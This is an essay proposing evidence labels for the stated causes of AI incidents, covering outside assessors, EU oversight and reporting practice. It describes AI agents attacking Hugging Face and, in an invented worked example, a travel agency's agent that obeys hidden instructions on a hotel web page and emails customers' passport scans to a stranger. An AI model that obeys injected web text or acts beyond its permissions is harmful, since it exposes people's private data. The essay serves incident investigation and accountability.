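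OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

Anthropic's written terms for METR look stronger, but "confidential information" could cover almost anything inside an AI company, and an agreed scope may leave out the cause that matters. Publication delays matter less if an assessor can refuse them. A delay of a few weeks while engineers fix a security hole is reasonable, but if the company has already published its own explanation, readers will have only that version until the assessor's report appears. Assessors could reduce this problem by announcing at once that a report exists and when they expect to publish it.

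Outside access has already changed what the public knows about one incident. METR's review counted roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, which people had believed involved only one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A report on an incident of that scale has to explain how the behaviour spread, as well as why any one agent misbehaved.

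Wijk and colleagues opened their report on that incident with a statement about redactions, and every such report should have one. Readers can't judge what is missing, but someone who saw it can tell them whether it mattered. The statement can also reveal that important evidence was withheld. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, it disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers then have to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying on the company's but not as good as seeing the evidence.

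All of this access depends on the companies' consent. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the Act for basing its most demanding obligations on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check. The Digital Omnibus provides some of that capacity. For AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office can now order access and explanations, require the company to keep data, and appoint independent experts to help. The AI Office can also carry out remote and on-site inspections, according to the law firm summary Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But under the text on EUR-Lex, its officials may enter only premises in the EU, and many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's records are probably in the United States.

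### A standard in three words

A useful standard has to work for an editor with two news articles as well as for an investigator with the logs. The simplest approach is to label each stated cause with a term that has a fixed meaning. This extends the AI Incident Database's "known" and "potential" labels by requiring particular kinds of evidence and adding a label for causes that somebody has ruled out.

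| Label | Evidence needed | Rough probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | A witness, a document or a known mechanism supports the cause, and nothing rules it out | 5% to 70% |
| Probable | Records show that the condition was present before the failure, and at least one test or document favours it over the strongest rival | 70% to 95% |
| Established | Reversing the condition in faithful reruns stops the failure, or the records leave no serious rival; somebody independent has checked this | Over 95% |
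| Ruled out | The condition was absent, came too late or made no difference | Under 5% |

The percentages are conventions, and other cut-offs would work if everybody used the same ones. The evidence column matters more, since people can feel 95% sure of something they haven't tested. There are two ways to reach "Established" because nobody can rerun a company with, say, a later launch date to test an organisational cause. Those causes have to rest on documents and interviews, as the NTSB's findings about Uber's safety management did.

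Among the earlier cases, the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests is an established cause, because two companies found that the same supplier's mistake had affected their models. Mythos 5's biased reading of the evidence is a probable cause, since Anthropic's reruns support it but no outsider has yet confirmed them. The shared database at Replit is also a probable cause. xAI's claim that somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 is only possible, as is the claim that AI contributed to the Minab strike.

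Each label needs four other things alongside it:

1. **Sources.** The entry names whoever first stated the cause and what they had examined. Ten articles based on one official count as one source.
2. **Rival causes.** The author lists the strongest alternative and the evidence for and against it. An author who can't think of one probably hasn't looked hard enough to write "probable".
3. **Logs.** The entry states which records exist, who holds them and until when. "No logs survive" is useful too, because it warns readers that the label may never improve.
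4. **Revision history.** Every change has a date and a reason, and the old wording stays visible.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is a fair model of how to correct a public report. OpenAI published it on 21 July 2026, added a dated update on 29 July, and later corrected other details. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that silently changing the claims would be a failure of public reporting but such corrections are not, because a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew at the time and why it changed its mind.

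Fixed meanings also make it possible to check whether editors use the terms correctly. Suppose a database labels many causes "probable", and good investigations later examine 100 of them. The investigations should confirm at least 70. If they confirm only 55, the editors are using the word too freely, since a true rate of 70% would produce a result that low only about once in a thousand times. The investigated cases may be unusual, but the comparison would still be more informative than anything available now.

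### Objections

**Cost.** Most databases have few staff, and a slow standard would leave them further behind. But an editor needs only a few minutes to write "possible" and name a source. Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents a year. If 900 entries take an extra 20 minutes each, 90 take three hours and 10 take 200 hours, the total is:

300 + 270 + 2,000 = 2,570 hours

That is about one and a half full-time jobs, and more than three-quarters of the work goes into 10 incidents. Companies or official investigators would have to do most of the work on those 10, because editors don't have the logs. The figures are invented, but the work will be similarly concentrated as long as few entries go beyond "possible".

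An agent's logs may contain private information such as medical questions, passwords or, as at the travel agency, passport scans. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough, because researchers have shown that people can sometimes be re-identified from anonymised data. But the standard doesn't require publishing the logs. The entry can state that they exist and who has examined them. The company can also publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log file. Editing the file changes the code it produces, so an investigator who receives the logs a year later can recalculate the code and check whether it matches the published one. A fingerprint can't show that the logs were complete when the company made it. Keeping the logs is also a privacy risk, so the company should delete them once the inquiry ends.

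A company that keeps a system prompt or its training methods as trade secrets can show them to an outside assessor, who then confirms or rejects the stated cause and describes what kind of evidence supports it. If the company refuses, the cause should be labeled "probable" or lower. This seems fair, and it gives companies with good evidence a reason to let someone check it, but a secretive company's explanation may never get the top label even if it is true.

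The most serious objection is legal risk. A company that writes "established: our permission settings caused the leak" has helped a claimant prove much of their case. The Commission says, according to act legal, that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but a company can hardly rely on that alone, because the facts in its report may still help somebody prove a claim. Legislators could copy the American rule for aviation and keep the official analysis of causes out of damages cases while leaving the logs available. Victims would lose a convenient summary but could still prove what happened. Without such a law, companies will probably keep their best explanations to themselves.

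The labels may reduce a different legal risk, that of misinforming the AI Office. Under the Omnibus, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request for information from the Office, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A company is much safer calling an untested cause "possible" than announcing it as the root cause and having to withdraw it.

No rule can stop journalists from dropping the word "possible" from a headline, as they dropped "reportedly" from earlier stories, and a company named as a possible cause could suffer for something it didn't do. Editors should avoid putting a merely possible cause in an entry's title, and keep the "possible" label in its own field so that anyone who downloads the data gets it too.

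### One entry before and after

This invented entry describes the travel agency's leak in the way that an early news story might lead an editor to record it:

> **Travel agency's AI leaks passports after phishing blunder.** An employee opened a phishing email, which caused the agency's AI agent to send customers' passport scans to a criminal. Cause: human error.

Two months later, under the standard, it would look like this:

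On 3 March, a travel agency's AI agent sent 40 customers' passport scans to a stranger while comparing hotels. One hotel's web page contained hidden instructions to email customer files. A newspaper first blamed a phishing email, but the agency's mail logs contain no such message.

| Cause | Label | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text on the hotel's page | Established | The agent leaked files in 46 of 50 replays with the text and in none of 50 without it; an outside security firm got similar results |
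| Permission to email any address | Established | The agent leaked nothing in 50 replays with outside addresses blocked; the same firm confirmed this |
| The model's tendency to obey text in web pages | Probable | Another model leaked files in only 4 of 50 replays, but only the agency has run this comparison |
| A launch date that left no time for security tests | Possible | Two former employees told a reporter; neither supplied documents |
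| An employee opening a phishing email | Ruled out | The mail logs for that week are complete and contain no such email |

- **Sources:** a newspaper story of 5 March, citing one unnamed employee; the agency's postmortem of 20 March; the security firm's report of 2 May.
- **Strongest remaining rival:** somebody used a stolen password to send the files. The login records show no outside access.
- **Logs:** the agency will keep the agent's actions and emails until the following March. It did not save the model's reasoning, so nobody can tell whether the model took the hidden text for the employee's own request.
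- **Revisions:** on 6 March an editor created the entry with the phishing email as "possible". On 21 March the editor ruled that out and added the hidden text and the email permission as "probable". On 3 May both became "established".

Fifty replays are enough here because the agent leaked files nearly every time. A rare leak would have needed several hundred.

The old entry gave a false cause from its first day. An editor using the standard on 6 March would have known no more about the leak, but would have written only that one unnamed employee had suggested a phishing email as the cause, that this was possible, and that nobody had yet checked the mail logs. Most real entries would never establish much more than that about the cause.
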